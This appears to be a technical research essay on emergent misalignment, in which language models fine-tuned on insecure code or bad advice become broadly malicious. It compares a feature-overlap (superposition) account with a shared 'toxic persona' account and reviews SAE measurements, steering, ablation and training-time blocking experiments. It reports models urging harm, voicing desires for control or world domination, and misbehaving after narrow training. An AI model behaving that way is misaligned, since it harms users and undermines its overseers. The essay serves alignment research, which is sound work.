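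The effect also occurs without code. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue number sequences, then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned on 14,927 of the results. The numbers often had bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, most often when the questions were formatted like the training data. Other researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical, financial or sports advice and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect also appears in a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that was never trained as an assistant, so safety training alone can't be the cause.

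### From a weight update to a neighbouring feature

The derivation is short. Let d_j be the direction of feature j, and suppose that fine-tuning on insecure code moves the activations h by a·d_insecure, where a is the strength of the push. If the model reads feature j by taking the dot product d_j·h, the reading changes by

Δfⱼ = a (d_j·d_insecure)

This is the first-order steering formula, with the direction that training strengthens in place of the steering vector.

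The formula assumes that the model reads and writes each feature along the same direction (in SAE terms, that the encoder and decoder are tied). The SAEs that Minegishi and colleagues used have separate encoder and decoder vectors, and the reversed steering effects in the previous section show that reading and steering directions can differ. The formula also treats the dictionary as fixed, although fine-tuning could rotate existing directions or create new ones. Finally, it has no threshold, so even a tiny push along one feature strengthens its neighbours.

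The assumption that the update lies along a single direction is easier to check. Minegishi and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices called adapters. Their adapters had rank 32, so each could change a layer's output along up to 32 directions. A rank-1 adapter can change it along only one, and Betley and colleagues cite research in which a single rank-1 adapter caused emergent misalignment. One direction can therefore be enough, but ordinary fine-tuning probably uses more.

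The derivation also leaves open what determines a. For a single layer that computes y = Wx, the answer is simple. One step of gradient descent on a training example with input x changes the weights by −ηgxᵀ, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to y. On a different prompt, with input x′, the layer's output then changes by

Δy = −η (x·x′) g

If −g points along d_insecure, feature j changes by

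η‖g‖ (x·x′)(d_j·d_insecure)

Spread therefore depends on two overlaps. The overlap between the new prompt and the training prompts determines how strongly fine-tuning shifts the model's activations on the new prompt, and the overlap between feature directions determines which features that shift affects. Minegishi and colleagues study only the second. With LoRA, the first overlap is between projections of x and x′ instead of the full inputs, but the dependence is otherwise similar.

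### Which prompts get the push

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured something close to the first overlap. They collected 822 real user prompts that a malicious model could answer harmfully. They used the model before fine-tuning to calculate how far each prompt's activations lay from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average received more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation was only −.07 before fine-tuning. These figures compare averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so distance would predict the answer to any single prompt less well.

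The form of the training data matters too. When Li and colleagues compared the same content as advice and as code, the code version produced about half as much misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that the format of the question also has an effect. Their models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when asked to reply in Python format.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, measured how fine-tuning two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models shifted their activations on training prompts and on unrelated ones. The more an unrelated prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more its shift resembled theirs. In a middle layer, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in resemblance, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%.

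These shifts are shared across prompts, as the derivation requires, but they span many directions rather than one. Zhang and colleagues found the main directions of change on training prompts and used them to reconstruct the shifts on unrelated prompts. They needed 128 directions to reach a cosine similarity of 0.7 to 0.9 with the true shifts.

Li and colleagues are sceptical of explanations based on model internals, including the one from Minegishi and colleagues, because these explanations rely heavily on particular training datasets. But the two approaches address different questions. Distance from the training data helps predict which prompts will receive bad answers, but it doesn't explain why the model gives malicious answers instead of, for example, Python code. A theory of neighbouring features is supposed to explain that.

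### How close insecure code lies to toxic text

To measure the second overlap, Minegishi and colleagues used existing SAEs for five models. They inserted secure and insecure programs into a prompt that ended "Classify this content as either insecure or secure:" and recorded which latents were active at the last token. For each label, they kept the 100 latents that correlated best with it. They also picked 100 toxic latents by comparing texts that scored at least 0.9 for toxicity with texts that scored at most 0.1.

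They then compared decoder vectors by matching each code latent with its most similar toxic latent and averaging the results. The table also includes the value that random directions would give.

| Model | Insecure–toxic similarity | Secure–toxic similarity | Expected by chance | Misaligned outputs after training on insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | .209 | .047 | .05 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .173 | .044 | .04 | 63 |
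| Gemma 2 27B | .139 | .051 | .04 | 6 |

The chance level in Gemma 2 2B is higher than the typical overlap of 0.021 because each latent is scored by its best match. The largest of 100 random cosine similarities averages about 0.05, or 2.5 times the typical size. The latents for secure code are therefore about as close to the toxic latents as random directions would be. The latents for insecure code are three to four times as close, which chance can't explain.

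The same pattern held at nearly every layer, and also in Gemma 2 2B for health, career and legal advice, where latents for incorrect advice were close to the toxic ones but those for correct advice were not. Minegishi and colleagues think that insecure code and toxic text lie close together because they occur together in training text, much as the months and Christmas did in the Wikipedia network. They speculate that similar geometry could explain subliminal learning, in which a model fine-tuned on number sequences from a model with a preference for owls develops the same preference, but they didn't test this.

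A similarity of 0.209 would have only a modest effect on behaviour. If training pushes the activations along one insecure-code direction by the size of a normal activation, the nearest toxic feature rises by 0.209 of that amount. Ordinary interference from 50 other active features would exceed this rise on about 8% of inputs, so a model that filters out such interference would probably filter out most of the rise too. To affect behaviour, the push would have to be much larger, or many insecure-code features would have to push on the same toxic feature at once.

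It is also unclear whether the toxic latents have much to do with misalignment. Minegishi and colleagues checked which words these latents make more likely, and at almost every layer the list consists largely of swear words. But none of the misaligned answers they print from Gemma 2 2B contains a swear word. One recommends opening a strip club for quick money, another proposes abolishing taxes and founding a cult, and a third says that women should not hold power. Either the toxic latents represent something broader than bad language, or other features produce these answers. Ablating the toxic latents in the fine-tuned model would help show which explanation is right.

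### Overlapping latents, or the same latents twice

An average of .209 could mean that all 100 insecure-code latents are somewhat close to toxic ones. It could also mean that a few latents appear on both lists. A latent that appears on both has a similarity of exactly 1 with itself, so a small number of them would raise the average a long way. If 17 latents were on both lists and the other 83 were no closer than the secure-code latents, the average would be

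(17 × 1 + 83 × 0.047) / 100 = 0.209

which is the reported figure. About 13 or 14 shared latents would account for the result in Gemma 2 9B, and nine for the one in Gemma 2 27B.

If the lists of latents for insecure code and toxic text don't overlap, the measurement is evidence of separate features with overlapping directions, as superposition predicts. If the lists share 17 latents, then some latents respond to both, which looks more like one shared feature.

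The paper doesn't give enough information to check how many latents the insecure-code and toxic lists share. Its appendices identify by number only eight of the insecure-code latents in Gemma 2 2B and none of the toxic ones. Two lists of 100 latents drawn at random from a dictionary of 16,000 would share fewer than one on average, so chance wouldn't explain substantial overlap.

The way the researchers selected the latents suggests a possible explanation for the observed contrast between insecure and secure code. They recorded the activations just as the model was about to classify a program as "insecure" or "secure", or a piece of advice as "incorrect" or "correct". A latent that represents a negative verdict could be active before both "insecure" and "incorrect". If it is also active on toxic text, it would appear on both lists, but not on the secure-code list.

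The words that the toxic latents promote also suggest that some of these latents may concern code. From the middle layers onwards, the words include pieces of program code such as curly brackets, "AppRouting" and "PropTypes", although the method also returns obvious noise. Minegishi and colleagues could resolve this by publishing the two lists of latents, or by recomputing the averages without any shared latents. Even then, the SAE itself could inflate some similarities, for example through feature absorption.

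### Does closeness predict misalignment?

In the Gemma 2 models, similarity and the number of misaligned outputs both fall as the models get larger. But with only three models, two unrelated measures would rank the models in the same order one time in six. Any other property that changes steadily with size would match the misalignment counts equally well.

The order of the models also depends on how the effect is measured. After training on *secure* code, Gemma 2 2B gave 56 misaligned outputs and Gemma 2 9B gave 16. Subtracting these leaves 41 extra misaligned outputs from insecure code in the 2B model and 47 in the 9B model, although the 2B model has the higher similarity. The 27B model still comes last, with six misaligned outputs in total.

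Across model families, the relationship disappears. Over the five models, the correlation between similarity and misaligned outputs is .03. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest similarity, at .303, but gave only 35 misaligned outputs, while OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 20B gave 81 with a similarity of .168. This is only weak evidence against the account, because the SAEs are not comparable. The Gemma SAEs have about 16,000 latents, the one for Llama has 32,000, and the one for gpt-oss has 46,000 and covers a single layer. The formula also allows *a* to differ between models, and nobody has measured it. Still, the data don't support the claim by Minegishi and colleagues that models whose insecure-code features lie closer to toxic ones are more prone to emergent misalignment.

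Minegishi and colleagues' results also go against the usual pattern, in which larger models show more emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found this pattern, and cite other research that found it in the Qwen and Llama families but not in Gemma. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and a correlation of .67 between severity and size. If feature overlap is the cause, overlap should increase with size in most families. Minegishi and colleagues tested several sizes only in Gemma, the known exception.

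The high count after fine-tuning on secure code is a reason to doubt the measurement. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that misalignment rates based on a handful of questions vary with the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than misalignment. A small model damaged by fine-tuning might give foolish answers that a judge marks as misaligned. They built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and found close to no misalignment in control models trained on harmless answers to the same prompts. A test like this could help show whether Gemma 2 2B still looks misaligned after fine-tuning on secure code.

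Such a test could also check a more specific prediction of the superposition account. Domingues and colleagues found that models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers on the eight original questions could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed. If overlap is the cause, the behaviours whose features lie closest to the training data should change the most, but counting misaligned answers can't show whether they do.

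Measures of the effect can also reflect superficial properties of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but this result turned out to depend mostly on response length. The same study found only limited evidence for stable signs of emergent misalignment inside the model.

### When the features and the behaviour change

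Minegishi and colleagues also tracked Gemma 2 2B during training. On the evaluation questions, the model's activations quickly became more similar to the insecure-code latents, while their similarity to the secure-code latents stayed flat or fell. Misaligned outputs and similarity to the toxic latents increased over the same period. The researchers interpret this as insecure-code features strengthening the toxic features near them.

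The overlap account predicts matching curves, but a shared feature would produce them too. The formula also predicts that each toxic feature should rise by a fixed fraction of the push, equal to its cosine similarity to the direction being pushed. This more precise prediction would be harder to match by accident. The researchers don't report this comparison. They also chose the layer where insecure and secure code differed most in their similarity to toxic latents, which makes a clear pattern more likely.

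Without a threshold, harmful features should begin to rise as soon as the insecure-code feature does. Betley and colleagues saw a delay in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Models trained on secure and insecure code wrote different code before step 40, but their preference for misaligned answers diverged only after about 40 steps. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* likewise reports that models master the training task before they become misaligned. Stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. In Gemma 2 9B, however, misaligned outputs rose rapidly early in training.

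A delay doesn't rule out superposition, because fine-tuning could gradually build up a push until it passes a threshold like the one in the pentagon. But a delay does mean the published formula is incomplete, because the formula leaves out what would determine when misalignment starts.

### Removing the data closest to toxic features

The paper's most practical result comes from filtering the training data. Minegishi and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code, measured how similar the model's activations on each sample were to the toxic decoder vectors, and removed the half with the most similar activations. They compared this with removing a random half and with using a language model to choose which samples to remove. The table also includes models trained on only one kind of code.

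| Training data | Misaligned outputs, Gemma 2 2B | Perplexity on insecure code, Gemma 2 2B | Misaligned outputs, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 97 | – | 63 |
| Secure and insecure code | 87 | 1.705 | 62 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 1.766 | 53 |
| Filtered by a language model | 59 | 1.820 | – |
| Half closest to toxic latents removed | 57 | 1.760 | 27 |
| Secure code only | 56 | – | 16 |

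Filtering by geometry cut the misaligned outputs in Gemma 2 2B by 34.5%, from 87 to 57, and in Gemma 2 9B by more than half. Sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain the difference from random removal, but it could explain the difference between 57 and the 59 that remained after filtering with the language model. There is therefore no good evidence that filtering by geometry reduces misalignment more than filtering with the language model.

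The language model was also a weak baseline. It was instructed to look for dangerous or clearly illicit code under headings such as violence, sexual content and criminal planning, and to ignore code that was merely buggy or badly written. Such a filter would miss many of the insecure programs, such as one whose only suspicious step is to give every user full access to a log file. A filter that looks for security holes would be a fairer comparison.

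Filtering by geometry may have worked because most of the samples it removed were insecure code. Minegishi and colleagues describe it as "filtering out insecure-code samples" but don't report how many of the removed samples were insecure. The misalignment counts suggest that most were. After filtering, Gemma 2 2B gave nearly the same number of misaligned outputs as it did after training on secure code alone. In Gemma 2 9B, filtering removed about three quarters of the difference in misaligned outputs between training on the mixed data and training on secure code.

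The perplexity figures suggest the opposite. A model trained on hardly any insecure code should have higher perplexity on such code than a model trained on half of the insecure samples, yet perplexity was slightly *lower* after geometric filtering than after random removal. The filter may have left many insecure samples in place and removed only the most harmful ones, which would be a much more interesting result. Or perplexity may depend little on the mix of secure and insecure code, since both are mostly the same kind of text. Reporting the share of insecure samples among those removed would settle this.

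The experiment does not test superposition specifically. The filter measures how close each sample lies to the toxic latents without using the overlap between toxic and insecure-code features, so it would work equally well if the two were a single feature.

Adding secure code to the insecure training data reduced Gemma 2 2B's misaligned outputs only from 97 to 87. This is strange because, in research on OpenAI models that Betley and colleagues cite, at least 75% of the training examples had to be insecure before emergent misalignment appeared. Training on secure code alone still produced 56 misaligned outputs. Together, these results suggest that many of this model's misaligned outputs have a cause other than insecure code.

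### What the control experiments say about overlap

The comparison models that Betley and colleagues trained are a harder test of the superposition account than anything in the paper that presents it. One model was trained on the same insecure code, but in its training data the user had asked for insecure code. If learning to write insecure code strengthens an insecure-code feature, and toxic features are strengthened because they lie nearby, this model should have become misaligned too, but it didn't.

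Defenders of the account can reasonably reply that the size of the push, a, depends on how wrong the model's predictions were. If the prompt asks for code with a security hole, the model already predicts one, so training has less to correct and a is smaller. The request may also activate features that lie further from the toxic ones. Researchers could test both explanations by repeating the similarity measurement on this dataset and comparing how far training moves the activations.

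The model trained to comply with harmful requests raises a similar problem. One would expect the harmful material in its training answers to strengthen toxic features directly, yet the model did not become broadly misaligned. This result fits better with the idea that the assistant's apparent character or intent is what spreads, as in the "toxic persona" of *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. An overlap account can explain the result if the relevant neighbours of insecure code are features for malicious intent rather than toxic language, but in that case Minegishi and colleagues measured the distance to the wrong features.

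The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational, because they have not tested whether changing the distance between features changes misalignment. Moving features within a trained model would be difficult. A more practical experiment would fine-tune on insecure code while blocking any movement of the activations along the 100 toxic decoder vectors. If the insecure-code features merely overlap with the toxic ones, blocking should have little effect on learning the task. In Gemma 2 2B, it would leave about 91% of the movement along a direction that has a similarity of .209 to one toxic latent and chance overlap with the other 99, so the model should still learn to write insecure code. If some latents are both insecure-code and toxic latents, blocking would remove their contribution entirely, and the task should be harder to learn.

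## One shared feature instead of overlapping ones

The main alternative to overlap is that the model already has one feature for harmful intent and uses it in every domain. In this account, training on insecure code strengthens the feature because it helps the model predict that code. Someone who means harm is more likely to leave a security hole without mentioning it, so predicting the code as the work of such a person fits the training data better. In the overlap account, training strengthens the harmful feature because it lies near the features for insecure code, whether or not it improves prediction.

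### The toxic persona

Researchers at OpenAI developed the second explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model and used it to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They measured how much each latent's average activation rose on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misbehaviour. They then steered the original model with 1,000 of the latents whose activation rose most, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while at least 90% of answers stayed coherent.

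The toxic persona, numbered 10 for its rank by rise in activation, was the strongest of the ten features. Adding its decoder vector made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The size of its rise in activation also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the domains tested. Its activation rose even when only 5% of the training data was bad and the model still gave no misaligned answers.

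The latent also responds to jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a character. When the researchers rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, some of the models named such a character in their written reasoning, for example a "bad boy persona". Because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, the researchers suspect that this training drew on something the model already had.

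Misalignment was also easy to undo. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of it. A similar amount of correct health advice left only 0.5% of answers misaligned, but that model still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. A shared persona explains this well, because health advice could weaken the persona and leave part of the coding habit in place. The overlap account has to assume that correct advice works by weakening the features for incorrect advice, because Minegishi and colleagues found that latents for correct advice were not close to toxic ones.

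### Do different fine-tunes strengthen the same direction?

If the feature is shared, fine-tuning on different datasets should strengthen the same direction, and removing that direction should reduce misalignment in all the resulting models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a test by Soligo and colleagues (2025), who subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it made many different misaligned models more aligned. The same method produced separate vectors for specific kinds of misbehaviour.

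Arturi and colleagues (2025), cited in Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), found that fine-tuning on different narrow tasks changes a model's weights in overlapping low-rank subspaces, meaning largely along a few common directions. This is consistent with a shared feature, but datasets whose features lie close together would also produce similar changes.

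Nadaf also found that the activations of three versions of Qwen2.5 14B, fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice, had shifted in nearly the same direction. The similarity was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found much less agreement in Qwen2.5 32B. They built one persona direction for each of four datasets (insecure code and three kinds of bad advice) by contrasting misaligned with aligned answers. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated vectors look similar. The researchers corrected for this by whitening, which rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. After whitening, the cosine similarity was 0.27 between the code and medical-advice directions and between 0.03 and 0.12 for the other five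 pairs. Repeated runs on the code data gave directions with similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so differences between runs can't explain the low values.

Whitening reduced the similarity between financial and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04. The unwhitened figure predicts interference if the model reads each feature along its own direction, but the whitened figure is the better predictor if the model's readings discount the variation that all texts share.

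Nadaf's 0.90 measures how fine-tuning moved the average activations. Three sets of bad advice could move that average in the same way because they share a format or tone. Fine-tunes on good advice would control for this, but random adapters don't.

An ablation by Drake and Eberstadt also limits the claim that all fine-tunes share one direction. Removing the medical model's own persona direction cut its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, but removing the code direction did not eliminate them. This seems to conflict with Soligo and colleagues' result, possibly because Drake and Eberstadt took the code direction from a LoRA-trained model and applied it to a fully fine-tuned one.

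### Blocking harmful features during training

Three studies closely resemble the blocking experiment proposed at the end of the previous section. Blocking the harmful features should reduce performance on the narrow task only if the task depends on them.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on bad financial advice and selected 20 SAE latents that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one. They then fine-tuned the original model again, adding a penalty whenever one of these latents moved further in the harmful direction than it did in a frozen copy of the original.

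Penalising the same 20 latents also worked on six other kinds of training data. On average, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93% and the model's success at giving the bad advice it was trained on by only 4%. Penalising random latents, or latents chosen only because they had shifted a lot, had a weaker effect or none.

Drake and Eberstadt removed their persona direction from the activations throughout training on insecure code, then tested the model without the removal. Nadaf did the same with a small subspace. To find it, Nadaf gave the original model identical answers after two instructions, one describing the writer as reckless and the other as cautious, and compared the activations. The subspaces for medicine, finance, sports and code overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones. Some of this overlap may come from the instructions, which all used the same sentence frame.

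| Study | Blocked during training | Broad misalignment | Narrow behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | 20 latents, by a penalty | Fell by 93% | Bad advice fell by 4% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | One direction | 1.6%, against 4.4% with a random direction removed | Insecure code 8.0%, against 10.4% |
| Nadaf | A subspace at three layers | 0.0%, against 27.5% with a random subspace removed | Bad advice 0%, against 89% |

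The first two results show that a model can learn the narrow behaviour without the harmful features, but not that ordinary training leaves those features out. A model may learn a narrow solution only when something blocks the broad one, which would fit the separate narrow direction that Soligo and colleagues reported in 2026.

Both behaviours vanished when Nadaf removed the subspace, which looks like the removal of one shared feature. But the subspace may also carry the general ability to write as a reckless adviser, in which case removing it would stop all bad advice. Nadaf also scored both behaviours on the same alignment scale, so the two scores are not independent measurements.

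The random subspace is a weak control. The experiment needs a control of this kind because, under superposition, removing any subspace damages the features that overlap with it. But Nadaf drew only one random subspace, and it probably contained much less of the model's activity than the persona subspace. A fairer control would remove an unrelated subspace that contains as much activity as the persona subspace.

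Nadaf also tried to edit the model's weights after fine-tuning to remove its disposition to misbehave but keep its ability to portray a bad author. If this had worked, broad misalignment would have fallen more than that ability. The score for this difference was −0.23, meaning that the ability fell more, but the uncertainty range included zero.

That test did not compare the persona subspace with random ones. Another test did, by preventing fine-tuning from changing the weights within a chosen subspace. Blocking the persona subspace reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers by 0.54, while blocking a random one reduced it by 0.15. The persona effect had borderline statistical significance (p = 0.033, or 0.052 when prompts were the unit of analysis), and the model also became much worse at portraying a bad author. Neither test shows that researchers can remove the disposition by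 itself.

### Does the harmful direction help the model learn?

The shared-feature account predicts that strengthening the persona lowers the loss on the training data. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by pushing Qwen2.5 32B along its persona direction before any fine-tuning. The loss on insecure code fell, with a slope of −0.52, while random directions had a slope of about zero. However, the slope for secure code was −0.37, so about 70% of the effect was unrelated to security holes.

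They also measured the slope after training all the weights on each of four datasets. Its size was 0.004 for insecure code, 0.106 for sports advice, 0.130 for financial advice and 0.150 for medical advice. The rates of misaligned answers followed the same order, at 0.1%, 6.4%, 13.9% and 21.7%. With four datasets, the two orders would match by chance one time in 24, and each figure comes from a single run.

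A stranger result supports the same prediction. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7B model away from the persona while training it on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%. Steering along random directions didn't raise them. The researchers think training strengthened the persona to compensate for the steering.

Overlap between separate features predicts much less compensation than a single shared feature does. Suppose the persona and bad-advice directions have a cosine similarity of c. Subtracting s along the persona direction lowers the projection onto the bad-advice direction by sc. Training can restore that projection by adding sc along the bad-advice direction, but this raises the projection onto the persona direction by only sc². At c = 0.3, that is 9% of the amount subtracted. A doubling of misalignment is easier to explain if the training task uses the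 persona feature itself.

Misalignment also depended on the number of directions available to fine-tuning. After training on insecure code, Qwen2.5 32B gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time with a rank-1 adapter, 1.3% with rank 64, and 0.3% when all the weights could change. Its tendency to write insecure code rose over the same range, though unevenly. If misalignment were a fixed fraction of the push toward insecure code, the two should have risen together. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity for a dedicated solution and so relies on the persona. The pattern doesn't hold for every model. Full fine-tuning on insecure code does misalign GPT-4o, and smaller Qwen2.5 models showed little misalignment at any rank.

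The evidence that intent matters is mixed. Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code does not cause broad misalignment when the user asks for the code for a legitimate reason, which fits a persona better than an overlap between kinds of code. Nadaf looked for this difference in the first training step and found that, with identical code, the step increased the preference for misaligned answers slightly more when the request gave no legitimate reason. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect common to both versions, and ordinary chat data had a larger effect than insecure code. After training, the version with a legitimate purpose gave more misaligned answers (4.5–8.0%) than the version without one (1.8–5.2%).

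Bad advice in several fields should also be stronger evidence of a harmful author than the same amount in one field. Nadaf fine-tuned a model on a fixed amount of bad data spread over four domains. This produced a larger shift towards misaligned answers than adding together the weight changes from four separate fine-tunes, one per domain. The extra shift was about a tenth of the total. It became negative when the measure also counted changes in the probability of aligned answers, and the judged answers showed no reliable increase in misalignment.

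### Several harmful features

A single persona doesn't account for the variety of misbehaviour. The ten strongest latents in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* included several for sarcasm, and their directions were more alike than random ones but far from identical. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona led it to recommend more illegal acts without reducing its accuracy, while steering with a satire latent did reduce its accuracy. Models trained on different data also misbehaved in different ways. Those trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. No single latent reproduced the behaviour of any of these models.

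For four open models, Vetter and colleagues took the activations of versions trained on bad answers and subtracted those of versions trained on good answers in the same field. The majority of the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most had no apparent connection to alignment. Many concerned conversation structure or particular tokens. Accidental overlap could cause such scattered changes, but so could differences in style between the good and bad answers.

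The researchers picked about 30 promising latents per model by their descriptions, and about 20% of these caused misalignment when turned up. The size of a latent's shift did not predict its effect. Random latents from the same lists almost never caused misalignment, so the chosen ones have a special role. In Gemma 2 9B, however, the three strongest latents produced different kinds of answer to the same prompt, one about world domination, one about rigid gender roles and one about mass mobilisation. The latents that caused the most misalignment were not always the ones that could remove it.

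The same study suggests that strengthening a harmful feature is not enough to make a model reliably misaligned. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated each of 23 harmful latents, and found many about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents raised 21 of the 23 latents but did not reliably produce coherent misaligned answers. Question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material were more effective at this. In Gemma 3 27B, they led to 10.4% misaligned answers, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents. One interpretation is that fine-tuning has to attach a harmful persona to the assistant's role. The overlap account would need a similar condition, because its formula predicts only that a feature will strengthen, not whether the assistant will act on it.

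Results from longer training also suggest that several features are involved. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained past one epoch (one pass through the data), misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty, even with all later layers frozen. They searched again and found other latents at the same layer that could cause misalignment, and penalising both sets kept it lower. The two sets could represent separate features, or parts of one broad feature that the SAE had split.

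### When close directions look like one

A cluster of overlapping features can respond to steering almost as a single feature would. Suppose k harmful features have directions of length one, and every pair has a cosine similarity of c. Their average direction then has a similarity with each of

√((1 + (k − 1)c) / k)

If ten features have a pairwise cosine similarity of c = 0.3, their average direction has a cosine similarity of 0.61 with each of them. A push along that direction raises all ten readings by 61% of the push's size, even though no single feature points that way. Researchers who average over many kinds of misaligned answer are likely to find this direction and may mistake it for a general harmful persona. Ablating it leaves each feature with 63% of its own reading at c = 0.3, but only 9% at c = 0.9.

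Angles alone can't settle the matter, even with perfect measurements. As long as the space has one spare dimension, the same k directions can be written as

wᵢ = √c · s + √(1 − c) · uᵢ

where s and all the uᵢ are perpendicular and have length one. In this form, every harmful feature consists of a shared part, s, and a part of its own. "Overlapping features" and "a shared component with variations" therefore describe the same arrows.

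The accounts still differ on whether the model uses s by itself. If later layers read s directly, a push along s should produce general malice even when no specific kind of harm is involved. If they read only the individual wᵢ, the push raises each reading by √c times the size of the push, or 55% of it at c = 0.3, and a filter may remove the weaker effects. Researchers could look for later weights that respond to s but not to the uᵢ, but they would first need reliable estimates of the individual features, which averages over misaligned answers don't provide.

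### Changing the angle between two features

A more direct experiment would vary the overlap while keeping the fine-tuning data fixed. Researchers could estimate the directions for insecure code and a harmful persona in a small open model, then continue general training on three copies of it. An added loss term would hold the cosine similarity between the two directions at 0 in the first copy, 0.2 in the second and 0.4 in the third. The researchers would then fine-tune all three copies on the same insecure code with the same settings.

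If overlap between the insecure-code and harmful-character directions causes the spread, the reading on the harmful-character direction should rise twice as much when their cosine similarity is 0.4 as when it is 0.2, and hardly at all when it is 0. If training instead strengthens a shared persona because that persona helps predict the code, the spread should depend much less on the angle between the directions. The model might also be unable to separate the two directions without losing its ability to recognise insecure code or harmful characters, which would be evidence for a shared feature.

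A further copy could bring the insecure-code feature close to an unrelated one, such as a feature for French text. The overlap account predicts that fine-tuning on insecure code would then make the model more likely to write French, while the shared-feature account doesn't predict this. If the model didn't write more French even at a similarity of 0.4, the overlap of about 0.2 that Minegishi and colleagues measured would be an unlikely cause of emergent misalignment.

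The main difficulty is that a model could satisfy the added loss term by moving its real feature away from the direction the researchers are tracking. They would have to check, before and after fine-tuning, that pushing along one direction changes the model's reading of the other by the expected amount. They would also have to check that the copies predict ordinary text equally well.

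## Feature splitting and how finely a model divides its concepts

Where a small sparse autoencoder (SAE) has one broad latent, a larger SAE trained on the same activations often has several narrow ones. This is called feature splitting. The number of latents is not a reliable count of the model's concepts, because researchers choose that number and the sparsity penalty can produce splits by itself. Even if harmful code and harmful advice get separate latents, a developer may not be able to change one without affecting the other.

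### From one latent to several

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) first described feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs of increasing size on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. In the SAE with 512 latents, one latent responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three for base64, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

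One of the three features responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third had no obvious pattern until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text.

Splits don't always form a tree. For example, some latents for technical writing at one dictionary size both split and merged to form the latents at the next size.

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model's "true features" come in clusters with very similar directions, and that a small dictionary covers each cluster with one latent. If so, the larger dictionary is closer to the true features, and the smaller one summarizes them. The rival explanation is that the true features are few and general, and the larger dictionary's narrow latents are combinations of them, such as "harm" plus "code".

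### Measuring a split

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured splitting on an easily checked property, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and recorded which latents were active on the word. For each letter, they trained a probe on the whole dictionary with a penalty that drives most weights to zero, kept the k latents with the largest weights, and trained a second probe on only those latents.

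Chanin and colleagues scored each probe by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged words that start with the letter) and recall (the share of words starting with that letter that the probe flags). A second latent adds little if the first covers the whole concept, but if the two divide the concept between them, the second raises recall and F1 jumps. They counted a split whenever an extra latent raised F1 by more than 0.03.

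In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, the probe for "L" improved clearly when it could use two latents instead of one, while the probe for "N" hardly changed. One of the "L" latents responded to lower-case "l" and the other to upper-case "L". In splits like this, using the second latent raised the probe's F1 by 0.05 to 0.10. Splits were more common in SAEs that allowed fewer active latents per word.

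The 0.03 threshold for the increase in F1 misses very uneven splits. Suppose one latent covers a share s of the cases with no false positives, and a second covers the rest, also with no false positives. The first alone has an F1 of 2s/(1 + s), and both together have an F1 of 1. The increase exceeds 0.03 only if s is below about 0.94, so the test would miss a latent for a kind of harm that made up less than about 6% of the cases.

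The method also needs someone to decide in advance that "l" and "L" count as one concept. Chanin and colleagues don't think such splits are necessarily a problem, since one latent may be more useful for some purposes and two for others.

### One concept of harm, or two

Suppose a small dictionary has a latent for "harm", and a larger one has separate latents for "harm in code" and "harm in medical advice". Two quite different models could produce this same pair of latents, so the split doesn't show that the model has two concepts or that editing one can leave the other unchanged.

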